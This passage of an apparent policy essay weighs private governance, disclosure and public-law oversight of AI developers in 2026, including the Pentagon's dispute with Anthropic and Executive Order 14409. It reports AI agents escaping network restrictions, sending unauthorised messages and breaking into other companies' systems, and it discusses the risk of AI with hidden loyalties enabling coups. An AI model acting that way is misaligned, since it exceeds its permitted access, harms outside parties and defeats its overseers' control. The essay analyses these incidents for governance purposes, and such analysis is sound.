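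| Inspectors know good practice when they see it | They had familiar designs and many veterans of the nuclear navy | Researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe |
| Inspectors see inside | Every plant admitted them | Anthropic has admitted outside evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to |
| Poor grades cost money | They could raise insurance premiums | No grades exist, and Anthropic doubts it can insure against catastrophe |
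| A public regulator can shut a member down | The federal regulator licensed every reactor | No federal licence exists, though the government has used export controls |

Like the nuclear operators, AI developers are few, and they have seen in the incidents of 2026 that one company's failure brings suspicion on all. They also learn from one another's accidents. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked another company, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three similar break-ins, and later a fourth. Anthropic did this without an industry institute, though it is roughly the kind of response the nuclear institute was meant to bring about after Davis-Besse.

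Competition is a serious obstacle. An operator in Ohio lost nothing by helping one in Pennsylvania, but a developer that explains its best safety methods may also reveal how it trains its models. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI complains that developers make safety decisions without knowing their rivals' standards. An institute could tell them, and OpenAI offers two principles as a start on shared standards. Ball's point about antitrust law applies here, because rivals that agreed among themselves to slow down might have to defend the agreement in court.

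The most serious gap is probably that no regulator has the power to act on an inspector's findings. When the government shut down Anthropic's models in June, it was not acting on an inspection report. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe outside evaluators as able to look and warn but not to stop anything. If evaluators found the AI equivalent of sleeping operators, they could only tell the company's managers and perhaps the public.

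Private inspection may still be useful in the meantime. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older safeguards, from referees to limits on stock trading, and found that almost all began as a single rule that someone adopted without waiting for the rest. Banks agreed to supervision among themselves before a statute made it binding. On this view, voluntary inspection of AI developers could be an early stage of public regulation, though it could also delay regulation, as Gantt fears.

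### What developers promised and what they did

Developers have now made enough promises and faced enough accidents to partly test the case for private governance. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

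Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company that pauses while others continue may lose its place at the frontier without making anyone safer, and this is a respectable argument for the change. But the pledge was most useful when rivals were close and stopping was expensive, which is the situation Anthropic now excludes. Anthropic also made the change on its own, whereas a nuclear operator that found its licence conditions inconvenient would have had to ask the federal regulator to amend them, and the regulator would have had to explain its answer.

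Yet six months later Anthropic did pause training of some unreleased models for several weeks, after its models' break-ins came to light, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI had already announced a pause. It stopped training again in September, and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It then halted the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

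OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence in the companies' favour. OpenAI had built the model and planned to sell it in October, no law required it to stop, and competitors were releasing models of their own. A company that cared only about revenue would have looked for a way to call the behaviour acceptable. OpenAI might still have feared lawsuits or another government shutdown, which would make this private restraint under the threat of legal or government action, as Ayres and Braithwaite would expect.

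On 30 November, eleven days after its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model from November to January and would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready. Smaller-scale research continued. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, and had set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei described the delays as costly.

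A six-week delay can matter when the leading companies are only a few months apart. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of restraint than the summer's pauses, which followed embarrassing break-ins.

Another measure shows the limits of acting alone. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new, more capable model in research to improve the next one, so that its staff can study the model first. Amodei, its chief executive, recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. He says the company may lengthen its wait over time, but for now it is less than a quarter of the shortest period he would require of all developers. The shorter wait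 may be sensible for a company whose rivals do not wait at all, but it suggests that competition restricts how much a developer will do voluntarily.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei gives a theory of how voluntary steps can spread, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits choose the company because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the employers they turned down. He says those employers almost always become more interested in the practice, but he gives no figures. One example of a commitment spreading involves embedded examiners, outside evaluators with continuing access to a company's models and records. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them in September, and OpenAI promised to do the same. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

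WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors did not punish the company for its caution. But the essay containing the announcement also said that Claude was helping Anthropic replace software bought from other companies, and Mynavi News links that passage to falls in the shares of several software firms. The rise may therefore have had little to do with safety.

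Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, which is at least candid of him after the change in February. He also concludes that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that refused to take part could endanger the public, and he wants compulsory rules like those for aircraft and drugs. In a June report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI had similarly written that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules. Companies sometimes ask for regulation because they expect it to burden smaller rivals more, so these statements do not settle the matter, but they do come from two of the companies on which private governance would depend.

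### How developers disclosed their accidents

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident is the fullest so far. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs and security tests got round restrictions on their network access, exchanged messages they should not have been able to send, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. In July, OpenAI admitted its agents' role. In August, it published a technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own.

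The outside reports were unflattering. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. A company that wanted only to protect its reputation would hardly have let outsiders establish that. The reports also allowed others to learn from the accident, including a scientific panel set up by the United Nations. The panel published a brief on the accident in September.

But Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. According to KTVU, OpenAI's announcement came about a week after Hugging Face detected the break-in. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic as early as May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. This weakens the claim that developers know best. They have the most information about their models, but OpenAI missed the importance of its evidence for two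 months, much as the nuclear industry did with the evidence about a sticking valve.

The same company, OpenAI, was slow to tell Australia about a breach of a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Officials who run such a portal cannot check for stolen records or warn patients until they know about a breach, though a developer may need some time to confirm what happened, and a hasty warning can be wrong. Australian law requires the organisation that holds personal records to report a serious breach, but this is of little use if only a foreign company knows about it. If OpenAI had owed a duty to disclose within a fixed time, Australia could at least have measured the delay against that limit.

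Google's case is worse for the voluntary system because it took a journalist's question for the public to learn what had happened. The company disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies the previous May during a test of the model's hacking abilities. The disclosure came after the Wall Street Journal asked about the matter, KTVU reports. In two of the cases the model found login details in a public repository, and in the other it guessed passwords. Google may have had reasons for saying nothing earlier, and it may have warned the companies privately.

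Anthropic deserves credit for searching its test records, because no outsider could have forced it to. But it searched only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to, and some of the break-ins it found dated back to April. Because each company had stayed silent, the others had not checked for the same fault.

### What a record that companies chose can show

Anyone judging the developers must rely largely on what the developers have released. That evidence still has value, but some parts of it deserve more trust than others.

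The disclosed accidents show that at least four developers had models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, counting a case at Meta listed by KTVU. Nobody can calculate from these disclosures how often such accidents happen or what share of them companies report. Comparing developers by their number of disclosed accidents would favour those that never search over those that search hard and publish everything they find.

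Outsiders can check some acts of restraint more easily than others. Anyone can see that OpenAI has not released GPT-6.1 Astra. It is hard to verify that Anthropic would have begun training its next model in November if it had not chosen to wait, or that the 18,000 security problems it says it fixed in its own systems were serious. Embedded examiners could help verify such claims. METR has reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and it published the uncomfortable estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR did this work at Anthropic's invitation, which the company could withdraw.

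Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish a commitment from a statement of good intentions. To make a commitment, a company should name the person who made the decision, give a date and a number that others can measure, and point to a power to stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. Anthropic's announcement of 30 November does fairly well on dates and numbers, and the delay shows that the company can stop itself. The announcement gives no outsider the power to stop the company, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would leave that power to a later contract or law.

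The record also supports a narrower conclusion, that companies disclosed more voluntarily when somebody else knew part of the story or was likely to find out. Hugging Face had detected the break-in, a newspaper had asked Google about its tests, and Anthropic searched its files when the whole industry was under suspicion. But discovering an unpatched flaw or a weakness in encryption harms no one who might notice, so the developer can stay silent for months without outsiders knowing it has anything to disclose.

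The evidence is therefore weakest on the knowledge that matters most here. Project Glasswing shows that Anthropic has been willing to share much of it, but is not evidence of what other developers have found and kept to themselves. Hadfield's register would narrow this gap by requiring developers to tell the government what they knew about a model's capabilities before deploying it. Developers would face penalties for omissions, and business customers could not lawfully buy an unregistered model. The disclosures would stay confidential, so attackers could not use them. However, the register might not cover a model that a company used only internally unless the law expressly included it, and the encryption weaknesses of December came from models that no customer had used.

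## The case against more state power over developers

Hadfield's register would give officials a confidential list of the most dangerous things that private companies know how to do. Critics of state power worry about how officials would use this list. A developer that learns how to break into phones has no police force and little reason to read a journalist's messages, whereas a government has police and sometimes has a reason to read them.

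### What a government could do with the knowledge

American agencies can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, as Amodei pointed out in February 2026. These records were of limited use against the general public when somebody had to read them, but a capable model can combine them into a profile of almost anyone. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson mostly sides with the government against Anthropic, but he admits that many supposed safeguards against surveillance depended on surveillance taking a lot of effort.

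Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a worse danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which is that AI could make it easier to seize power illegally. Anyone attempting this has always needed helpers, and helpers can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials, a ruler would need the cooperation of far fewer people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry especially about systems that obey one person, systems with hidden loyalties, and advanced capabilities that only a small group can use.

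On this view, a developer's freedom to refuse government demands matters a great deal, because whoever trains a system decides which orders it will refuse. A government that controlled the developer could have those refusals removed. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers write rules against such misuse into their government contracts. Anthropic tried to do something similar with the Pentagon.

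But they also worry about the heads of AI companies, as Cotra does. They want several independent groups to have access to the best models, auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and laws to require these precautions. Their work is an equally strong argument against letting a single office or a chief executive both learn what models can do and command their use.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

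American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

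In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon demanded new terms permitting "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had written the surveillance laws without AI in mind. On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei and his colleagues that their concerns were "understandable" and gave them three days to drop the limits. If they refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused.

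On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even if that business was unrelated to defence. Thompson observed that Anthropic depends on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for computing, which all have Pentagon contracts, so the ban, taken literally, could have wrecked the company. He also thought the ban went beyond what the law allowed.

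Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, using two statutes. The next morning, the official whose memorandum had called Anthropic "hostile" emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each statute. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. The statute before her covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. The statute also did not let Hegseth forbid contractors' private dealings. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum completed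 after the announcements of 27 February. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was friendlier to the government in the other case. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the matter. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during a war.

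On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this second statute is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to decline certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought its motive irrelevant. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements, and that the need for speed justified hearing the company only after the designation.

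Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate", in a list that begins with sabotage, must mean something hostile or deceptive. Otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful term it disliked. The National Law Review adds that, without this limit, a software company might qualify merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive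 in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by 3 December.

In the meantime, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and may forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The appeals court's ruling does not stop other agencies from using Claude. Even the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos in April, according to news reports that Judge Lin cited.

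### Who should set the terms

Thompson objects that nobody elected Amodei. Congress decides by law which surveillance is allowed, and the Pentagon answers to an elected president. Thompson thinks neither should have to accept limits that a company executive chose. He quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, who adds that words such as "autonomous" and "defensive" are vague, so whoever interprets them in a crisis holds real power. Some evidence supports this worry. A Pentagon official testified that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits, but that the military would have had to telephone the company for permission.

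Thompson calls this a good argument, but his own argument is about power. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson reasons, no government will let a private company build it and then dictate terms to the military. He concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. His forecast may well be accurate, but it does not show that the government would be right to act this way. Thompson himself says that surveillance by AI calls for new laws and stronger oversight.

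The critics answer that a company does not take command of the army by declining to sell it something. The Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, as the California court stressed, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Voters elect Congress as well as the president, and Congress had never given Hegseth the power to forbid contractors from doing private business with Anthropic.

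This answer is convincing as long as the government has other suppliers, but those suppliers also make private refusal a weak check on the state. The Pentagon lost one supplier when Anthropic refused, and gained another the same day. If Anthropic had been the only capable supplier, its refusal would have been a powerful check, but a board that voters cannot remove would have decided military policy. People who want lasting limits on surveillance therefore have good reason to prefer Gantt's remedy, in which elected representatives write those limits.

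The dispute also shows how hard a government can press a company that refuses its demands. Anthropic survived. According to the National Law Review, the D.C. Circuit noted in September that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban. But Anthropic had expensive lawyers, many other customers and a model the government wanted. A smaller developer facing the same threats might have given in before a judge saw the case.

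### Executive Order 14409 and the restrictions of summer 2026

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show the government their most capable models early. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the government access for up to thirty days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which may be long before the public can use it. This differs from common descriptions of the order, such as De Mooy's, which puts the thirty days before release. If Anthropic had followed this procedure with Mythos Preview, officials would have had the model before Apple or Microsoft did.

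De Mooy also says the NSA leads the group that designs the review. Formally, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security share the work with the Defense Department, which acts through the NSA's director. But the director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials and using classified tests of hacking ability. So an agency that exploits software flaws for espionage chooses which models are dangerous enough for the government to examine first.

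Trump's order classifies the tests but does not require secrecy for the rest of the framework. According to De Mooy, the White House decided later to keep the rest secret. She adds that within days of the signing, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that assesses models, to stop publishing its findings.

The order is more modest in other respects. Trump specified that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval. He also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A company choosing its own partners might overlook these institutions. But Trump also specified that the order creates no enforceable rights, so a hospital that never received this help could not sue, and neither could a developer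 that thought officials had treated it unfairly.

The executive order gave officials no power to take Anthropic's models offline, so they imposed the nineteen-day shutdown in June through export controls, which restrict what may go abroad or to foreign nationals. Yet according to De Mooy, the shutdown affected every organisation that relied on the models, and the government acted "without published criteria or a defined path for reinstatement".

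Export controls on commercial technology normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress exempted most decisions under that law from the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires American agencies to explain their decisions and lets people challenge unreasonable ones in court. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or that the law does not authorise it. But if the June order rested on the 2018 Act, the government chose a power that carries few public-law duties.

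The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was milder. For two weeks OpenAI released it only to a limited group. By August about 100 organisations had approval for early access to frontier models, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. The executive order invites developers and the government to select trusted partners together, so approving a list is consistent with its text. But officials had until 1 August to design the framework, and according to De Mooy, both the staged release and Anthropic's shutdown happened in the eight weeks before that deadline. She thinks the companies went along because resisting would have been worse for them.

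Officials may have had good reasons in both cases. If they had learned that a hostile government was about to steal Anthropic's models, for example, a sudden shutdown could have been sensible. But customers cannot tell a sensible shutdown from a vindictive one without some statement of reasons. They had reason to be suspicious in June because the same administration had tried to cut Anthropic off from its business partners less than four months earlier.

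### Whether central control slows discovery

Adam Thierer makes the economic case against state control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He describes markets as a process of discovery, in which many companies try different ideas and customers reveal which ones work. Officials who controlled AI would have to decide in advance which companies and technical approaches to support, and he expects competition and invention to suffer. He argues mainly against public ownership, including partial ownership through government shareholdings.

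The argument also applies to an agency that decides who may use a model to look for flaws. Anthropic's partners found far more flaws than Anthropic did, probably in part because they know their own software. Requiring an agency to approve every searcher would likely have led to fewer searchers and fewer fixes.

State secrecy can keep useful discoveries from the public. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at Britain's GCHQ worked out public-key encryption, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The agency made little use of it and kept it secret until 1997. American academics discovered the idea independently and published it in 1976, and it now helps to protect most payments on the internet. If GCHQ had been the only organisation allowed to work on the problem, the public might have waited another twenty years.

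But a company can centralise discovery too, as Anthropic did with its early limits on what Glasswing's members could share. And a short government review need not slow progress much. EDUCAUSE Review's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that industry representatives objected to a longer review period before Trump signed the order. He settled on thirty days, which is less than the six weeks by which Anthropic later delayed its own training run.

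Thierer also accepts "generally applicable regulations" as a more sensible way to address concerns about AI. His argument is strongest against a state that directs research. It barely applies to a rule requiring a developer to warn a software maker within 30 days, which would spread knowledge faster.

### Is the objection to public law, or to its absence?

Judge Lin's findings closely match the public-law duties. She found that the government exceeded its powers when it banned contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. Its reasons were thin, and some came only after the decision. It held no hearing, and it withheld the documents behind the designation until Anthropic sued. Anthropic won on these points because the government owed it duties that a court could enforce. A hospital with the same complaints about how Anthropic treated it would have had no case.

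Much of the evidence against state power therefore shows officials acting without public law or in breach of it. De Mooy proposes five questions for telling lawful oversight from mere discretion, and the executive order, as published, does poorly on most of them.

| Question | What De Mooy asks for | What the published order provides |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Public categories of capability, even if the tests stay secret | A decision by the NSA's director, using classified tests |
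| How long can a review last? | A fixed limit, then release unless officials invoke a named legal power | Up to 30 days, with no rule on extensions |
| Who gets early access? | Published criteria | A joint choice by developer and government, with no criteria |
| How can a developer object? | Written reasons, and an appeal to a different authority | No appeal |
| What does the public learn? | Yearly figures, and prompt notice of any restriction | Nothing |

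The secret framework may fill some of these gaps, but customers and hospitals cannot rely on rules they are unable to read. De Mooy shows that officials could publish more without helping attackers. For decades the government published the technical limits above which encryption and computer hardware needed an export licence, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

Publishing clear rules lets people see mistakes in them and argue for changes, but the rules can still be bad. The US limits on encryption exports in the 1990s had published criteria, yet they led American companies to ship deliberately weakened encryption to foreign customers. Some browsers and servers still supported it in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could force some connections to use it.

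A critic can also reply that public law fails when officials invoke national security. In the dispute that Judge Lin also considered, the D.C. Circuit upheld a designation that the Pentagon had made without first hearing from Anthropic. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic complains in its petition that the majority excused the steps the Pentagon skipped because they would not have changed Hegseth's mind. If courts read security statutes this generously, a new law on dangerous capabilities could give a president another way to punish a company that displeased him.

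This is the critics' best argument, and it should affect how lawmakers write any duty. Lawmakers could define its terms narrowly and have disputes heard before the government acts, except in real emergencies. They could also separate the office that receives a developer's secrets from the agencies that spy, buy weapons or prosecute. The Census Bureau is separated in a similar way, by a law that forbids it to give people's answers to the police. But Congress suspended that protection in 1942, during the Second World War, and the following year the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry living around Washington.

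Some public-law duties would give the executive no new knowledge or power. The law could require a developer to warn a software maker about a flaw by a deadline, tell a hospital why it got no access to a model, or answer to a judge for a decision, without any security agency learning about the flaw. The argument that the state could abuse its power is weak against these duties, much stronger against compulsory reporting to an agency like the NSA, and strongest against a government power to approve releases.

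The government can also learn what developers know without such a law. OpenAI and Anthropic told officials about the encryption weaknesses but did not publish the terms of those disclosures, so outsiders do not know whether the terms limit what the NSA may do with the information.

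## Whether courts could hold a developer to public law today

Suppose a volunteer maintains a free program that thousands of hospitals and banks use to compress files. She asks an AI developer in San Francisco for access to its restricted model so she can find the program's flaws before attackers do. The developer refuses in one sentence and ignores her request for reasons. She has no contract with the company, so she asks a court to treat it as a public body, which would have to hear her, explain its decision and let a judge review it.

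She would probably lose in the United States, Britain and the European Union, though for different reasons. One version of her American claim is stronger than the rest because officials now help choose who gets some models.

### Whether the developer does the government's job

In the United States she must show that the developer was a state actor when it refused her. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, set out two requirements in *Children's Health Defense v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). The harm must come from a rule or right that the government created. The company must also perform a traditional public function, act jointly with officials, be compelled by them, or have some other sufficiently close connection with the government.

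The public-function test owes much to *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), a U.S. Supreme Court case about Chickasaw, a town near Mobile. A shipbuilding company owned the town's streets, sewers and shops, and paid a deputy sheriff to police it. The deputy arrested Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, who was handing out religious literature near the post office against the company's rules. The Court reversed her conviction because Chickasaw worked like any other town, even though a company owned it. The justices reasoned that an owner who opens property to the public for his own advantage loses some control over the people who use it.

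The maintainer could argue that widely used software is as necessary today as Chickasaw's streets were to its residents, and that whoever decides who may search it for flaws has power similar to that of the company that owned the town. But the developer never opened its model to the public the way the company opened Chickasaw. The Supreme Court has also been reluctant to extend *Marsh*.

Catherine Jackson made almost the same complaint as the maintainer. A private electricity company in Pennsylvania cut off her supply over an unpaid bill, and she argued that it should first have given her notice and a hearing. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her, even though the state regulated the company in detail and it had at least a partial monopoly. A private company performs a public function only if it exercises powers "traditionally exclusively reserved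 to the State", and Pennsylvania had never had a duty to supply electricity. An American household's right to dispute a private electricity company's bill therefore comes from utility law, not the Constitution. In a 1978 case from Memphis, the Court held that customers of a city's own utility do have constitutional protection.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) makes the maintainer's claim even harder to win. New York City had chosen a private nonprofit to run Manhattan's public access television channels, which state law required to be free and first-come, first-served. The nonprofit suspended two producers who had made a film criticising it. The Court held, five to four, that the nonprofit was not a state actor. The majority said that "very few" functions meet the test, among them running elections and company towns, and that a government licence,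 contract or monopoly does not turn a company into a state actor. The dissenters thought that the nonprofit had taken on the city's constitutional duty when it agreed to run the channels.

The maintainer would lose under this test. Security firms, academics and hobbyists have looked for software flaws for decades, so it has never been exclusively a government activity. Even the dissenters' reasoning would not help her, because no American government has a duty to give maintainers access to AI models.

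### Whether working with the NSA changes the answer

Joint action is more promising, but the developer's general cooperation with the government would not be enough. In the Meta case, an anti-vaccine group claimed that Facebook had labelled the group's posts and disabled its donation button in concert with federal officials. The Ninth Circuit required an agreement on the particular action, not just a shared wish to reduce misinformation. Meta had built a portal for officials to flag posts, but this did not make it a state actor as long as its own employees decided what to do about them. The court had taken the same view in *Rogalinski v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2023), holding that "consultation and information sharing" did not amount to joint action unless it led to the act in dispute.

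By this reasoning, the NSA's use of a developer's model does not make the developer a state actor towards the maintainer, and nor does the fact that it told the agency about weaknesses in encryption, because neither has anything to do with her application. If the company had agreed to stop some of its research at officials' request, a researcher whose project it cancelled as a result would have a better argument than the maintainer.

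An older dispute over access to a nuclear plant is closer to hers. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas & Electric, shut out a contractor's employee named Mathis because it suspected him of using or selling drugs. In 1989 the Ninth Circuit let him sue because he alleged that the federal nuclear regulator had informally required the company to exclude people like him. He lost in 1996 because the evidence showed only that the company knew officials were worried about drugs and wanted to please them. In its Meta decision, the Ninth Circuit repeated its 1996 reasoning that companies may try to head off regulation without becoming "the state's agents".

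The maintainer's prospects therefore depend on who turned her down. If the developer's staff decided alone, she is in the position of Mathis in 1996. But Anthropic reportedly vets each member of its least restricted tier jointly with the government, and Executive Order 14409 invites developers and officials to choose "trusted partners" together. If she had applied to such a scheme and an official had vetoed her, her case would look more like the one Mathis was allowed to bring in 1989. It would be stronger still if the official had objected to her for criticising the president, because she would then have a free-speech claim as well as a state actor.

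She may never find out who turned her down. Before a court will order the company to hand over its files, she must allege facts that make it plausible that the company had an agreement with officials. The company has told her nothing, and without the reasons she is suing to get, she can't allege those facts.

Government secrecy could also get in her way, as it did for AT&T's customers in *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2006). They accused the telephone company of giving the NSA millions of people's messages and records. The government asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to dismiss the case to protect state secrets, and AT&T claimed immunity. Judge Vaughn Walker rejected both arguments. He reasoned that officials had already confirmed some of the surveillance, so AT&T could say in general terms whether it had written authority to help with that part. AT&T conceded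 that it could have declined to help. But in 2008 Congress let the attorney general have such suits dismissed, according to EFF, the digital rights group that helped lead them, and the customers never got a trial.

### What she would gain by winning that point

Even if the court found joint action, the maintainer would still have to show that the developer had violated one of her constitutional rights. The right to a fair hearing protects only life, liberty and property, and the Supreme Court has long held that a mere hope of receiving something is not property. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a state university in Wisconsin declined to rehire a lecturer on a one-year contract without giving reasons. He lost because nothing had entitled him to another year. The maintainer never had access to the model, so she would probably lose this claim even if the NSA itself had refused her.

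The Administrative Procedure Act would not help her, because it binds agencies and not the private companies that work with them. She could not expect damages either, because in 2001 the Supreme Court refused to let people claim them from private companies that violate the Constitution while acting under federal authority. At best she would get an order requiring the developer to reconsider without the unconstitutional motive.

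If officials had forced the company to refuse her, she might do better to sue the officials. The Ninth Circuit doubted that a company would be the right defendant if it was itself a victim of government pressure.

### Common carriers and the free-speech defence

Long before the American Constitution, English judges made some private businesses serve strangers. An innkeeper with a free room had to take in a traveller who could pay. A common carrier, a business that offers to transport goods or people for anyone, had to carry them at a reasonable price. The seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale extended the idea to the owner of a port's only public wharf, whose property he called "affected with a public interest". In *Allnutt v Inglis* (1810), the judges applied Hale's principle to a London dock company that had the only warehouses where merchants could store imported wine before paying duty.

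American courts used Hale's phrase "affected with a public interest" mostly to decide what legislatures could do. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court relied on it to uphold a state law that capped the charges of Chicago's grain warehouses. By 1934 the Court had concluded that the phrase meant only that the state had an adequate reason to control an industry. Forty years later, Catherine Jackson asked the Court to treat every business affected with a public interest as a state actor. The Court declined because doctors, lawyers and grocers would all have qualified.

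The maintainer could ask a state court to apply the old common-law duty to AI models without a statute. Judges created the duty, so they could in principle extend it. But a carrier owes it because it has offered to serve everybody, and the developer has made clear that it will not. Carriers could also refuse dangerous goods, and the developer would give much the same reason for refusing a hacking tool to someone it has not vetted. If the maintainer won, she would be entitled to service on fair terms, which is more than a right to reasons would give her, but judges would be wary of ordering a company to provide a model it considers dangerous. Statutes avoid these difficulties by specifying which businesses must serve whom, and on what terms.

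The developer would probably also argue that the First Amendment protects its choice. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to display. A developer could say the same about choosing how to train a model and who may use it. The argument is weak when a customer wants the model to check her own code, because refusing to supply a tool expresses very little. In 2006, the Court upheld a law that pressured law schools to admit military recruiters because the law regulated what the schools did, not what they said. The Court in *Halleck* left open how far a legislature may make private owners carry other people's speech.

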